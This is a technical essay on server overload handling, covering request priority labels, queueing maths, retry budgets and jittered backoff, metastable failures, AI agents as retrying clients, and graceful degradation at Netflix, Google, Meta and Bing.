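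WeChat also tried assigning the second priority by login session instead of by user. People whose requests failed tended to log out and straight back in, and the new session sometimes gave them a better priority. Zhou and colleagues found that users could learn to do this habitually. The extra logins, which WeChat ranks above all other requests, also added load to a system that was already overloaded. Under the current system, logging in again doesn't change a user's priority.

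Zhou and colleagues ran an encryption service on three servers, with a capacity of about 750 requests a second. A messaging service on three other servers called it one to four times per task and repeated a refused call up to three times. They compared DAGOR with CoDel, SEDA and random refusal. With one call per task, all four performed about equally. With two calls, DAGOR's success rate was around 50% higher than that of CoDel or SEDA, and its lead grew with three and four. DAGOR's success rate stayed close to the theoretical maximum throughout. When all four kinds of task were mixed, single-call tasks succeeded more often than the others under CoDel, while all four succeeded at about the same rate under DAGOR.

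In the comparison of success rates, every request had the same business priority, so DAGOR's advantage must come mostly from the user priority. The result is strong evidence for refusing requests from the same users everywhere. It doesn't test whether WeChat ranks its actions well. The evidence for that is the complaint figures and more than five years of use.

### Netflix's playback requests

Netflix has tested labels in a controlled experiment and in a real incident. *Enhancing Netflix Reliability with Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding* (Mendiratta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes PlayAPI, the service that supplies what a device needs to start a video. While someone is browsing, the device sends pre-fetch requests for titles they might choose. When they press play, it sends a user-initiated request. The video takes slightly longer to start if a pre-fetch request fails, but it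 may not start at all if a user-initiated request fails. About half of playback requests are pre-fetch requests, according to *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix*, a November 2025 talk by Mendiratta and Fedorka.

PlayAPI used to have a single limit on requests in progress, shared by user-initiated and pre-fetch requests, so a surge of pre-fetching could stop people from watching. Running each kind of request on separate machines would have prevented this, but it would have cost more, and user-initiated requests couldn't have used spare capacity on the pre-fetch machines. Netflix instead divided the limit between the two kinds, with a setting of 1.0 for user-initiated requests and 0.0 for pre-fetch requests. User-initiated requests can use the whole limit, while pre-fetch requests have no guaranteed share and can use only what is left. If the limit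 is 100 and 70 user-initiated requests are in progress, up to 30 pre-fetch requests can run. The labels have no effect when the total is below the limit. The server reads the label from the request's header, so it can refuse a request without reading the rest of it.

To test this, engineers added two seconds of delay to pre-fetch calls on two servers, one with the old limiter and one with the new. These calls almost always take less than 0.2 seconds, so the delayed ones quickly filled the available places. On the server with the old limiter, user-initiated and pre-fetch requests failed at the same rate. On the server with the new limiter, only pre-fetch requests failed.

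A few months later, an outage stopped many customers from watching. When it ended, Android devices sent pre-fetch requests at twelve times the earlier rate, apparently because failed requests had queued up. The success rate fell as low as 20% for pre-fetch requests but stayed above 99.4% for user-initiated ones. At one point PlayAPI was refusing more than half of all requests. The old limiter treated both kinds alike, so it would probably have refused more than half of the attempts to start playback at that moment.

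Labels help less when most of the excess traffic is important. During a popular live event, critical requests to Netflix surged and took capacity from the lower levels, but Netflix still couldn't serve them all. Critical requests succeeded more often than those one level down, which succeeded more often than the rest.

Other Netflix services now use the same method with four levels: critical, degraded, best effort and bulk. In one experiment, engineers turned off autoscaling on a service that normally adds machines at 45% processor use. The service refused non-critical requests above 60% and critical ones above 80%. Traffic rose to more than six times the level that would normally trigger autoscaling, but the service kept completing requests at a steady rate and within a reasonable time. When autoscaling is on, refusals don't interfere with it because they start well above 45%.

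Netflix also checks whether its labels are right. Teams originally classified their own requests and made mistakes. Some requests that seemed important had adequate fallbacks, while others had unintentionally become critical. Engineers now make a request fail on purpose and watch a measure such as whether the next episode starts. The label is wrong if a high-priority request's failure has no effect or a low-priority request's failure has one. Where possible, the software then repeats the request without the fault so that the viewer can still watch the episode. This method detects only harm that Netflix can see in its own data.

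### Waiting times with two classes

Priorities can also determine how long accepted requests wait. *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (Cobham, 1954) studied this effect for the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group, using the example of urgent messages that overtake routine ones on a crowded channel.

The M/M/1 server from the first section now receives two classes of requests. It finishes each request it starts, then takes the next one from class 1 if any are waiting, and otherwise from class 2. The load of each class, written ρ₁ or ρ₂, is the share of the server's time that that class's requests need. All times are in units of the mean service time.

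A new request first has to wait for the one in service. Let R be the average time this takes. The server is busy a fraction ρ₁ + ρ₂ of the time, and with exponential service times the remaining work is on average one full service time, so R = ρ₁ + ρ₂. A class 1 request also waits for the class 1 requests ahead of it, which by Little's law need ρ₁W₁ on average. This gives W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, or

W₁ = R/(1 − ρ₁)

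A class 2 request waits for everything ahead of it in both classes, and also for class 1 requests that arrive later and overtake it. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, adds up these terms:

W₂ = R + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂

and solves for W₂:

W₂ = R/((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂))

Suppose essential requests have a load of 0.30 and all others 0.65, so that R is 0.95.

| Arrangement | Wait in top class | Wait in lower class |
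| --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | 19 | 19 |
| Only essential requests in top class (load 0.30) | 1.36 | 27 |
| Mislabelling raises top class to 0.90 | 9.5 | 190 |
| Every request in top class (load 0.95) | 19 | – |

If each request takes 10 milliseconds to serve, a wait of 19 service times is 190 milliseconds. Adding the request's own 10 milliseconds gives 200 milliseconds, the figure in the first section's table for 95 requests a second.

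With correct labels, essential requests wait one-fourteenth as long as before, and the others wait about 43% longer. The labels don't reduce the server's work, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Queue with priorities*. The average wait across all requests is 19 in every row.

The top class is protected even when the server is overloaded. If the other requests grow to a load of 0.90, the total load is 1.20 and the lower queue grows without limit. The server is then always busy, so R is 1, and essential requests wait 1/(1 − 0.30), or about 1.43. This protection disappears if the top class's own load approaches 1, so it matters who may use the top label.

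### Label inflation

In the second row of the table, a caller in the lower class can cut its wait from 27 to about 1.4 by changing its label. If enough callers do this to raise the top class to 0.90, essential requests wait 9.5, seven times as long as before. The incentive to relabel also grows, because callers who still label their requests honestly now wait 190 and could cut that to 9.5 by switching. Once everyone has switched, all requests wait 19 again and the labels are useless. This can happen without bad faith, as long as each team judges its own work to be important.

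*Aequitas* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports this "race to the top" in Google's data-centre networks. Programs sort their requests into performance-critical, non-critical and best-effort, and the network has three corresponding classes of service. After an overload made an application miss its latency targets, the application often received a higher network class, and traffic gradually moved upwards. About 17% of performance-critical requests were sent below the highest class, while more than half of best-effort requests were sent above the lowest. One cause was that developers usually labelled a whole application at once, so a critical application's backups were marked critical too.

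Putting one trusted system in charge of labels removes much of the opportunity to misuse them. Netflix's gateway assigns each request a priority based on the function the device calls and the device's state. Services behind the gateway may lower the priority, for instance to fetch an optional extra for an important page, but may not raise it. If a service needs a higher priority, Netflix treats this as a mistake in the gateway's rules and corrects it there. WeChat used to let teams adjust business priorities for their own services, but withdrew the option because the settings caused errors and were very hard to manage across teams.

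A gateway still depends on what outside callers report. Mendiratta and Fedorka warn that a malicious caller might raise its own priority, so they also recommend per-user limits.

Google can limit a customer's use of the top label by setting a separate quota for each criticality value. Gmail, for example, could have a total quota of 4,000 processors but only 500 for CRITICAL_PLUS requests. If it marked everything CRITICAL_PLUS, it would soon exhaust the 500. The Gmail team therefore has a reason to save the label for the requests that need it, and can identify those requests better than the database can. These quotas are hard to set. Uber's database customers kept asking for changes to theirs, and they would presumably ask even more often if the quota covered the top level.

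Prices have a similar effect without a fixed ceiling. In the two-class example, the top label saves a caller about 26 service times per request, so a charge would deter callers who value that saving at less than the charge. Rajomon's tokens work on this principle. But prices favour callers who can pay, so they reflect potential harm only if callers with similar needs have similar budgets. *Learnings from Deploying Network QoS Alignment to Application Priorities for Storage Services* (Buckley, Pazhooheshy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's network uses both prices and quotas on long-distance links. Users typically pay for bandwidth and have a quota at each priority level, and the network may downgrade traffic when demand exceeds capacity.

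### Aequitas

Aequitas lets callers choose their own labels but moves excess high-priority requests to the lowest class. The network switches divide each link between the three classes by weight, 8:4:1 in most of the three-class tests, so the top class can always get at least 8/13 of the link. Each sending machine keeps an admission probability for every destination and for each of the two upper classes, starting at 1. It then handles a request marked for the top class as follows:

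1. Send the request in the top class with the current probability. Otherwise send it in the lowest class and notify the program.
2. When the request is complete, compare its network delay with the target for the class it used.
3. If the delay was too long, lower the probability for that class by 0.01 for each full-sized packet in the request.
4. If the delay was acceptable, raise the probability by 0.01, but only once per fixed interval.

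The probability never falls to zero, because the machine needs some top-class requests to find out when conditions improve.

A machine that sends more top-class requests also misses the target more often, so the probability that its requests stay in that class falls faster. In one simulation, two machines shared a link of 100 gigabits a second. One marked 80 gigabits a second as top priority and the other marked 40, and each ended up with about 20 in the top class. When the second machine marked only 10, nearly all of its traffic stayed in the top class, and the first machine could use the capacity the second left free. A machine that exaggerated therefore gained no advantage over one that had already reached its fair share.

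In a simulation with 33 machines, Aequitas kept the top class to between 23% and 26% of traffic, whether senders had marked 25% or 60% for it. With 60% marked, the slowest one in a thousand top-class requests took at least 83 microseconds without Aequitas and 16 with it, against a target of 15. The same measure for the lowest class fell from 543 microseconds to 236. Zhang and colleagues conclude that speeding up one class need not slow another. But Aequitas had moved about a third of all traffic from the top class to the lowest, and for those requests the measure rose from 83 microseconds to 236.

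Aequitas demotes requests at random. A program can respond to the notification by marking fewer requests as important, but until it does, a vital request is as likely to be demoted as a trivial one. Shares also don't depend on need, so a sender with an unusually large number of critical requests will have some of them demoted to the lowest class, even if it labels them all accurately. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a central quota server to guarantee some applications a larger share, but they didn't build one.

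The production evidence for Aequitas covers only its first phase, in which Google matched the network class to the priority of each request rather than to that of the whole application. Mismatches fell from as much as 80% to nearly zero. In a sample of fifty clusters, the network delay of the slowest 1% of requests fell by 10% on average. Demotion had been tested only in simulations and on 20 machines. Three years later, Buckley and colleagues again described only the first phase in their paper on Google's storage systems.

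By their account, the hardest part of the project by far was persuading teams to accept a lower network class for some of their requests. Google worked through its customers one at a time, and about 72% of requests to Spanner, one of its large databases, now travel in the class that matches their priority.

Some teams' fears about using a lower class were unfounded. One large customer had settled by trial and error on putting all its traffic in the middle class. In one of its clusters, the middle class carried 10.7 times as much traffic as the lowest but had only four times the weight. When both classes were busy, the lowest therefore had about 2.7 times as much capacity per unit of traffic as the middle. Moving the customer's best-effort requests down a class made the slowest of them faster. This gain is possible only while the lowest class is underused, which label inflation tends to cause.

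### How many levels

Engineers disagree about how many levels are useful. Google has discussed adding more to classify requests more finely, but kept four because they suit almost every service and each extra level would require more resources in every system that uses the labels. Netflix also chose four for its services, most of which receive requests of only a few different priorities.

Uber used four levels of importance in QALM, an earlier load shedder, but never dropped requests in two of them, which covered core infrastructure and the main steps of a trip. In one test, an important caller and an unimportant one each sent about 2,300 requests a second to the same service, and QALM dropped only requests from the unimportant one. Never dropping some requests is safe only if the server has room for all of them, because otherwise its queue again has no limit.

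WeChat splits each business priority into 128 user levels, which gives it thousands of levels in total and much finer control over load. If a server has only four levels and one of them holds 60% of the traffic, moving the cut-off past that level adds or removes 60% of the traffic at once.

These positions are compatible, because WeChat's staff rank only a few tens of actions. The 128 user levels only break ties, in the same way on every server, and don't reflect importance. A system with four levels could add such a tie-breaker without requiring finer judgements. Netflix breaks ties by chance instead. Within a level, each server independently refuses requests with a probability that rises with load. A request from a partly refused level can therefore be accepted by one service and refused by the next, which wastes work, as Zhou and colleagues describe.

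Priority levels only rank requests, so even the lowest level gets through when there is room. Some lower-priority requests can get through at saturation too. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026) describes a scheduler that divides a limited allowance of calls to outside services and avoids leaving any unused. When several limits were saturated at once, about 10 to 15% leaked across priority levels, and operators who want strict priority would need to add a hard filter. An emergency order to stop one class of traffic would also require such a filter.

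## How clients should behave when refused

Refusing a request relieves a server only if the client stays away for a while. The server in the first section can complete 100 requests a second and receives 120. If refused clients give up, it refuses 20 requests a second. If every client instead makes up to three attempts in quick succession, the server receives about 222 attempts a second and refuses 122 of them. It still completes only 100, so one client in six gets no answer, the same as without retries. The retries almost double the traffic, and each one that succeeds uses capacity that would have served another client.

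Retries can make a small overload grow. Google describes a server that can accept 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100 new ones. Clients retry the 100 refused requests a second later, so the server then receives 10,200 attempts, then 10,300, and so on. If clients give up after ten attempts and the server chooses which requests to accept at random, the total levels off at about 27,000 attempts a second, if the server doesn't crash first.

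Retries are still useful for brief, isolated failures. If one request in a thousand fails because of a brief network fault, a second attempt nearly always works and adds only 0.1% to the traffic. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish", because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chances. Retrying does little harm when failures are rare, but a client often can't tell a brief fault from an overload.

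### Attempts multiply across layers

Retrying does more damage when several programs in a chain do it. Suppose a script in a web page calls a server, which calls a second server, which calls a database. If the script and both servers each make up to three attempts and the database refuses everything, one click sends the database 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts. Google's example has four attempts at each of three layers, which makes 64, and Amazon's has three attempts at each of five layers, or 243.

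These are worst cases. If the database refuses each attempt independently with probability q, the average number of attempts per click is

(1 − q²⁷)/(1 − q)

This gives 2 attempts when the database refuses half of them, 9.4 when it refuses nine in ten, and 27 when it refuses all of them. The load therefore multiplies most when the database is least able to handle it.

Both companies recommend retrying at only one layer. Google chooses the layer directly above the one that refused. If that layer's attempts fail too, it passes up either a less complete answer or an error marked as not to be retried. Retrying only at the top of the chain would also prevent the multiplication of retries, but the lower layers would have to repeat completed work.

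### Google's retry limits

The right response to a refusal depends on how many machines are overloaded. If only a few are, the client should try again immediately, because the next attempt will probably reach a machine with room and costs only a few network round trips. If most are overloaded, it shouldn't retry at all. A single refusal doesn't reveal which is the case, so Google uses three limits:

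- A client makes at most three attempts per request. Three refusals in a row suggest that the whole data centre is busy.
- A client retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. This is its retry budget.
- Each request carries a counter of earlier attempts, and each server keeps a record of recent counters. If many requests are second or third attempts, other servers are probably refusing work too, so the server replies "overloaded; don't retry".

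Suppose clients make X new requests a second and the data centre refuses nearly all of them. With only the first limit, retries can raise the traffic to just under 3X. Adding the retry budget limits it to about 1.1X. In the example at the start of this section, the server would receive about 132 attempts a second instead of 222.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, builds a different kind of budget into the libraries its customers use to call its services. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a store of 500 tokens. A retry uses 5 tokens if the service refused the request because the client was sending too much, and 14 if the failure looked like a temporary fault. A successful retry returns the tokens it used, and a request that succeeds at the first attempt adds one token, up to a maximum of 500. When the tokens run out, the library reports errors to the application without retrying.

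With the default of three attempts, the token store starts to drain when about 32% of attempts are refused, or when about 22% fail with temporary faults. If a service refuses every attempt, each request uses 10 tokens on two retries, and the client stops retrying after 50 requests. If every attempt fails with a temporary fault, it stops after about 18. Google's budget takes effect earlier because it limits retries to 10% of requests, even when most of them succeed.

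Amazon prefers tokens to circuit breakers, which stop all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold. A circuit breaker switches the system between two modes, which is hard to test, and it can delay recovery considerably.

### Exponential backoff with full jitter

Clients also need to choose when to retry. With exponential backoff, the limit on the wait doubles after each failed attempt, up to a cap. With full jitter, the client picks a random time between zero and that limit:

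wait = random(0, min(cap, base × 2^attempt))

Here "attempt" is 0 for the first retry. When a service refuses a request for sending too much, AWS's libraries use a base of 1 second and a cap of 20 seconds. One client's waits might look like this:

| Retry | Limit on the wait | Average wait | One client's random waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
| 2 | 2 s | 1 s | 0.4 s |
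| 3 | 4 s | 2 s | 3.1 s |
| 4 | 8 s | 4 s | 2.6 s |
| 5 | 16 s | 8 s | 11.8 s |
| 6 | 20 s | 10 s | 6.5 s |

By default, the libraries stop after the second retry. The later rows apply only if a developer raises the limit on attempts.

The randomness matters because clients refused at the same moment would otherwise all retry at the same moment. If the server with 20 queue places refuses 1,000 clients at once and they all wait exactly one second, it accepts about 20 of the retries and refuses the rest. It finishes those 20 in a fifth of a second, then sits idle until the next wave. With full jitter, the 1,000 retries are spread over the whole second, so the server stays busy and accepts about 120.

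Clients can become synchronised even if they start at different times. *Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) cites simulations by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which unsynchronised machines on a network gradually began sending at the same moments, and adding randomness stopped this. Amazon's engineers found the same bunching in their customers' scheduled work, which often starts in the first seconds of a minute or just after midnight. Spreading it out let them do the same work with fewer servers.

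Some methods of adding randomness keep a minimum wait and randomise the rest, while another bases each wait on the previous one. *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that full jitter did best in AWS's simulations on server load and completion time combined. Backoff without jitter did so badly that AWS left it off the comparison charts.

Backoff only postpones retries. If 120 new clients arrive every second for an hour and each makes up to three attempts, the server eventually receives about 222 attempts a second whether the clients wait a tenth of a second or ten seconds. Waiting helps in short overloads because the excess load has passed by the time the clients return. In a long overload, most of the reduction in load comes from limiting the number of retries.

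The server's error code also affects how long a client waits before retrying. Web services commonly refuse excess traffic with code 429 (too many requests) or 503 (service unavailable). AWS's libraries treat a 503 without further explanation as a temporary fault and use a base of 50 milliseconds, so the first retry comes after 25 milliseconds on average. After a 429 marked as a refusal for excess traffic, the first retry comes after half a second on average. Google suggests code 503 for a server with too many requests in progress, so a client following AWS's rules would return to such a server 20 times sooner than if the server had sent the marked 429.

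A server can also specify how long a client should wait. Some AWS services include a retry-after time in the error, but the libraries accept it only within bounds and never wait more than 25 seconds, which is far too short for an emergency order that might last hours. The libraries don't retry after a permission error, so an operator carrying out an order would do better to return one.

### Adaptive throttling

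The methods so far limit retries, but first attempts alone can overload a server. Google's client software therefore uses adaptive throttling, in which the client refuses some requests before they reach the network. The client tracks how many requests the application tried to send in the past two minutes (requests) and how many of them the server accepted (accepts).

The aim is to send at most K requests for each one the server accepts. The client may therefore send K × accepts and has to refuse the other requests − K × accepts. Dividing this by the number of requests gives the share to refuse. The share would be negative when the server accepts everything, so the formula has a floor of zero. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero and keeps the share below 1, so the client never stops sending completely:

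p = max(0, (requests − K × accepts)/(requests + 1))

Suppose an application attempts 400 requests a second and the server accepts 100. Over two minutes, the application attempts 48,000 requests and the server accepts 12,000. With K = 2, p is almost 0.5, so the client sends 200 requests a second and the server refuses 100 of them. With K = 1.1, p is 0.725, so the client sends 110 a second and the server refuses 10.

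Google usually prefers K = 2, despite the extra refusals, because clients detect sooner that the server has room again. If the server in this example suddenly had room for all 400 requests, a client with K = 2 would be sending all of them after about 66 seconds. With K = 1.1 it would need nearly 14 minutes, because it could send only slightly more than the server had recently accepted. A lower K makes sense for services where a refusal takes almost as much work as an answer.

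Adaptive throttling works badly when each client rarely sends requests. A phone app that sends one request every five minutes has no requests on record from the past two minutes, so it always sends. A million such phones would send over 3,000 requests a second, all unthrottled. Google notes that giving these clients more information about the server's state tends to take a lot of resources.

AWS's libraries have an optional mode that slows down first attempts as well as retries. It applies one limit to everything a client sends, so a refusal by one database table delays requests to other tables that have spare capacity. AWS therefore advises against it as a default, but suggests it for clients that call a single operation at high volume, as some AI workloads do.

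### Metastable failure

Retries can keep a server overloaded after the original cause has gone. In one of the first section's examples, answering a request took 10 milliseconds of work and refusing one took 5. That server can handle 80 requests a second without refusing any. But suppose a brief surge makes it refuse everything, and each refused client tries up to three times in total. When traffic returns to 80 new clients a second, they make 240 attempts a second, and the server can refuse at most 200. It has no time left to answer any requests, so every client makes all three attempts. The server can't start to recover until fewer than 67 new clients arrive each second.

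*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern and described examples from years of operating large systems. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) restates the definition. A system is vulnerable if it can handle its normal load but might not recover from a temporary overload. A trigger, such as a surge or a faulty update, starts the overload. A sustaining effect, such as retries, then keeps the system overloaded, with very little useful output, even after the trigger has gone.

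Operators often accept this vulnerability because it saves money. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service handle 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database.

In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. After five minutes, the researchers raised the traffic to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5 for half an hour. The server recovered when its queue had 35 places, but never recovered when it had 150.

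The timeout explains the difference. A full queue of 150 holds 15 seconds of work, three times as long as a client waits, while a full queue of 35 holds only 3.5 seconds. With the long queue, every client times out and makes all six attempts, so 5 requests a second become 30 and the queue stays full. Traffic would have to fall below about 1.7 requests a second, a third of its normal level, before the queue could drain. Isaacs and colleagues reproduced the collapse on real machines with Amazon's internal communication software, although retries made up a 20% higher share of requests there than in the simulation.

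Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common metastable failures are, and studied 22 cases at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade were metastable. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and surges in load were a factor in about 35% of incidents. Engineers used load shedding to recover in over 55% of cases.

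These percentages cover only failures severe enough for a public report, and the researchers sometimes had to guess the mechanism from a short description. The survey is good evidence that retries are a leading cause of long outages, but it can't show how often a system with retries will fail, because an overload that a well-designed client prevents produces no report. AI services have had such failures too, and Isaacs and colleagues cite a recent outage at OpenAI.

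Adding retries lowers the error rate on a normal day, but it can also turn a small outage into a retry storm (Brooker, 2021). Ordinary monitoring can hide this danger, because an engineer who watches only the error rate will conclude that more retries make the system better.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google's cloud services failed around the world on 12 June 2025 because of a fault in Service Control, the program that checks requests against customers' quotas and policies. According to Google's incident report, as quoted by Willison (2025), the company had added a new quota check on 29 May. The new code lacked proper error handling, and engineers had no setting to enable it gradually. It never ran during the region-by-region rollout, because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, such a change reached the database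 tables that Service Control reads, and its servers crashed.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code within 40, Cyber Security News reports. Most regions recovered within two hours. But in us-central1, one of the largest, the restarting servers overloaded a database table they all used. Google acknowledges in its report, reposted on Ventrata's status page, that Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff. Full recovery in that region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, most of it after the faulty code was off. To end the overload, engineers limited how quickly servers could start and sent some traffic to other databases.

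The database's clients in this case were Google's own servers. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* had advised that every client making remote calls use backoff with jitter, but one of the company's most important programs still didn't. An operator of an AI service has much less control over its clients, most of which run on other companies' machines.

### AI agents as clients

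Many requests to AI services come from agents, programs in which a language model chooses each next step, such as editing a file or searching the web. At the lowest layer, agents use the same kind of client library as other programs. Most official libraries for calling language models retry with jittered backoff by default, according to tianpan.co, which advises developers to check. AWS documents that the library for Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models, typically makes three attempts.

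Agents can add more layers of retries. A coding tool may run the library inside its own retry loop, and the model may read the error message and try the step again. If the library, the tool and the model each make three attempts, the AI service again receives 27 requests. The library and the tool have fixed limits, but the model can keep trying until it changes its plan or reaches a limit the developer has set on the whole task.

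Long tasks give developers a reason to allow more attempts per call. Suppose a task needs 50 calls to a model and the service refuses half of all attempts at random. With three attempts per call, each call succeeds seven times in eight, but only about one task in 800 completes all 50 calls. Finishing at least half the tasks would take seven attempts per call. A developer whose agent keeps losing an hour's work will probably raise the limit, although that won't let the service complete any more calls. WeChat's method of giving all the requests in a task the same priority would help.

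Retry budgets also work less well if each agent has its own. AWS's store of 500 tokens usually belongs to one client object in one process, so an operator who runs 10,000 agents in separate processes has 10,000 full stores. If the service starts refusing everything, these agents can make a million retries before their stores are empty, and every newly started process adds another 500 tokens. Agents that a scheduler starts at the same moment will also tend to get their first refusal at the same time.

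Retrying a model call only wastes capacity, but an agent that retries an order for a part after a timeout may buy the part twice. Amazon therefore advises against retrying operations with side effects unless the service can recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

Agents can be easier to slow down than people because nobody may be watching a screen. An agent that processes documents overnight can wait an hour with little harm, and its developer can build that wait into the program. Without such a rule, however, an unsupervised agent may keep retrying all night, long after a person would have given up.

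In Zhang and Wang's experiment, clients that retried each call up to three times under a fixed rule kept an AI server overloaded long after the burst had ended. A model that decides for itself when to retry could do better or worse, depending on its instructions and the information in the error message.

### Limits that the server enforces

A server can't make a client back off. Until recently, several of AWS's own libraries, including those for Java and Python, had no standard retry budget by default and could keep retrying at the full rate throughout an outage. In May 2026, AWS announced a common set of retry rules, which it says became the default on 10 November. Developers can still raise the number of attempts, and in the older libraries a single setting restores the previous behaviour. New rules also take time to reach clients. Google warns that correcting a mobile app's behaviour can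 take weeks, because millions of users have to install the update.

As with criticality labels, clients have an incentive to put their own requests first, because those that retry aggressively do better than those that hold back. If a server refuses half of all attempts at random, a client that tries once has a 50% chance of success, while one that tries ten times has a 99.9% chance. As more clients retry aggressively, the server refuses a larger share of attempts, and the clients that hold back do even worse.

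Servers can reduce this advantage. Under WeChat's user priorities, a retry has the same priority as the first attempt, so it succeeds only if the cut-off has moved. Per-customer limits help if they also count refused attempts, because each retry then uses up part of the customer's allowance. Breakwater goes further by requiring a credit for every request, although a client that ignores this rule can still send traffic that the server has to discard.

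A server can also delay its refusals. Yanacek reports that Amazon makes refused requests wait at least as long as successful ones in rare cases where refusing a request immediately takes more resources than holding it. A client that waits for each reply before retrying then can't retry sooner than it could after a success. This works only if a waiting request uses very little memory and doesn't occupy a worker thread. A client can also get around the delay by opening more connections.

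When total load exceeds capacity, Google recommends dropping a share of all traffic, including retries, before it reaches the overloaded system. An AI service could do this at the gateway, where refusing a request takes little computation. Suppose an emergency order stops a million agents that retry indefinitely, and each refusal takes 0.1 milliseconds of processor time. If the agents back off to AWS's cap of 20 seconds, each returns every 10 seconds on average, and the gateway needs about ten processor cores to refuse them. If they retry immediately after each refusal, 20 times a second, it needs about 2,000 cores. Some agents would move to another AI provider, and the rest would all return when the order ended unless the operator restored service in stages.

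## Serving cheaper answers instead of none

An overloaded server can also give each caller an answer that takes less work to produce, which engineers call graceful degradation. Google suggests that a search engine could search only a small share of its usual pages, or a service could read a local copy of its data that may be slightly out of date. According to Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation*, Google Search favours higher-ranked pages under heavy load, which makes the results somewhat less accurate, and recomputes them when the load falls.

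The server in the first section needs 10 milliseconds per request and has to refuse one request in six when 120 arrive each second. If it reduces the average work to 8 milliseconds, it can complete 125 a second and refuse none. Even these reduced answers take some work, so enough traffic will still overwhelm the server, and Google then returns errors.

### Brownout

*Brownout* (Klein, Maggio and colleagues, 2014) automated this choice. The name comes from electricity grids, where operators lower the voltage to avoid a blackout. A programmer marks part of a page as optional, such as an online shop's recommendations of similar products. For each request, the server computes that part with probability Θ, called the dimmer. When the dimmer is set to 0.5, about half of visitors see recommendations.

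A controller regularly adjusts the dimmer to hold the response time t at a target. It assumes that t is proportional to the dimmer, so that t = αΘ, and estimates α from recent measurements. The new setting is

Θ + (1 − p)(target − t)/α

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. Suppose the target is 1 second, the dimmer is at 0.8 and responses take 2 seconds, so α is 2.5. With p = 0.5, the dimmer falls to 0.6 and the response time should fall to 1.5 seconds, which halves the error. With p = 0.9, the dimmer falls only to 0.76 and nine-tenths of the error remains. A low p reacts faster but tends to overshoot, because real response times aren't proportional to the dimmer.

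Klein and colleagues tested this on a demonstration shop with 100 simulated users. They changed the shop's processor capacity every 100 seconds, within a range of half a core to four cores. With the dimmer fixed at 0.5, some users waited up to ten seconds, and the shop took a minute to catch up after capacity returned. With the controller set to p = 0.5, the slowest responses mostly stayed under two seconds, and the shop recovered from each cut in less than 20 seconds.

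The shop needed four cores to show recommendations to everyone but only a fifth of a core to show none. Brownout can save only the work that goes into optional parts, and Klein and colleagues had added the recommendation engine themselves, so this twentyfold saving doesn't show how much other services would save.

### Meta's Defcon

*Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta gives optional product features switches that staff can use while the software is running. One switch makes the software list comments by time instead of ranking them with a model. Engineers test each switch on a small share of users to measure how much capacity it saves and how it changes people's behaviour. They then assign it to a level according to its effect on users. Turning on a level also turns on the switches in all milder levels.

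| Level | Intended for | Target saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Normal operation | None |
| 3 | Small surges, such as New Year's Eve | 5% |
| 2 | Loss of a data-centre region | 10% |
| 1 | Rare emergencies, such as a global outage | 20% |

These targets are modest because Meta designed Defcon for the failure of one part of its infrastructure, and each part holds about 5 to 12% of total capacity. In one test, Meta diverted traffic from two data-centre regions at peak time and turned on level 2. The news feed saved 3.2%, a search service 6%, and two shared data stores 2% and 8%. All four figures are below the general 10% target, which Meza and colleagues attribute to each product setting its own target. The two data stores had no switches, but they saved work because other services sent them fewer requests.

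When Meta turned on every level 1 switch for one product, people spent 11% less time in the app, and interactions such as comments and reactions fell by 5%. Turning on the switches for a single feature raised video watching by 2.4%, because people found other things to do in the app. A switch can therefore move some load elsewhere instead of removing it.

On 27 October 2022, an unexpected surge on Facebook coincided with the daily peak. Staff turned on level 3 at about 6:35 a.m. Pacific time, but demand kept rising, so they moved to level 2 at 7:15. They restored all features at about 8:00, and Facebook avoided an outage. Server switches take effect within seconds, while those in phone apps take a couple of minutes. Because the software keeps changing, teams retest how much each switch saves at least every three months, and once a quarter Meta tries the switches on all its users.

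### Bing's tested combinations

Some Meta products have hundreds of switches, too many to test every combination. Microsoft's search engine Bing allows only six combinations for web search, and engineers test each one in advance. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li et al., 2026) describes the controller that chooses among them every two minutes. In January 2026 the controller handled nine surges, the largest at 2.38 times the normal peak. Bing's relevance score fell by at most 0.425 points, within the company's limit of 0.5.

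Before this system, each Bing service degraded by its own rules. In one incident, a load spike of under ten minutes lowered the relevance score by 1.11 points, and more than four hours passed before repeated searches gave consistent results again. The two cases had different causes, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much coordination helps. But every service stayed available during the earlier incident, which shows that services can protect themselves and still give users poor results.

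Degradation that works well can hide a fault. Bing once had too little capacity for a model and degraded its results every day for over two weeks. The problem seemed minor because relevance and error rates stayed within their limits. Microsoft now also tracks how often, how deeply and for how long Bing degrades.

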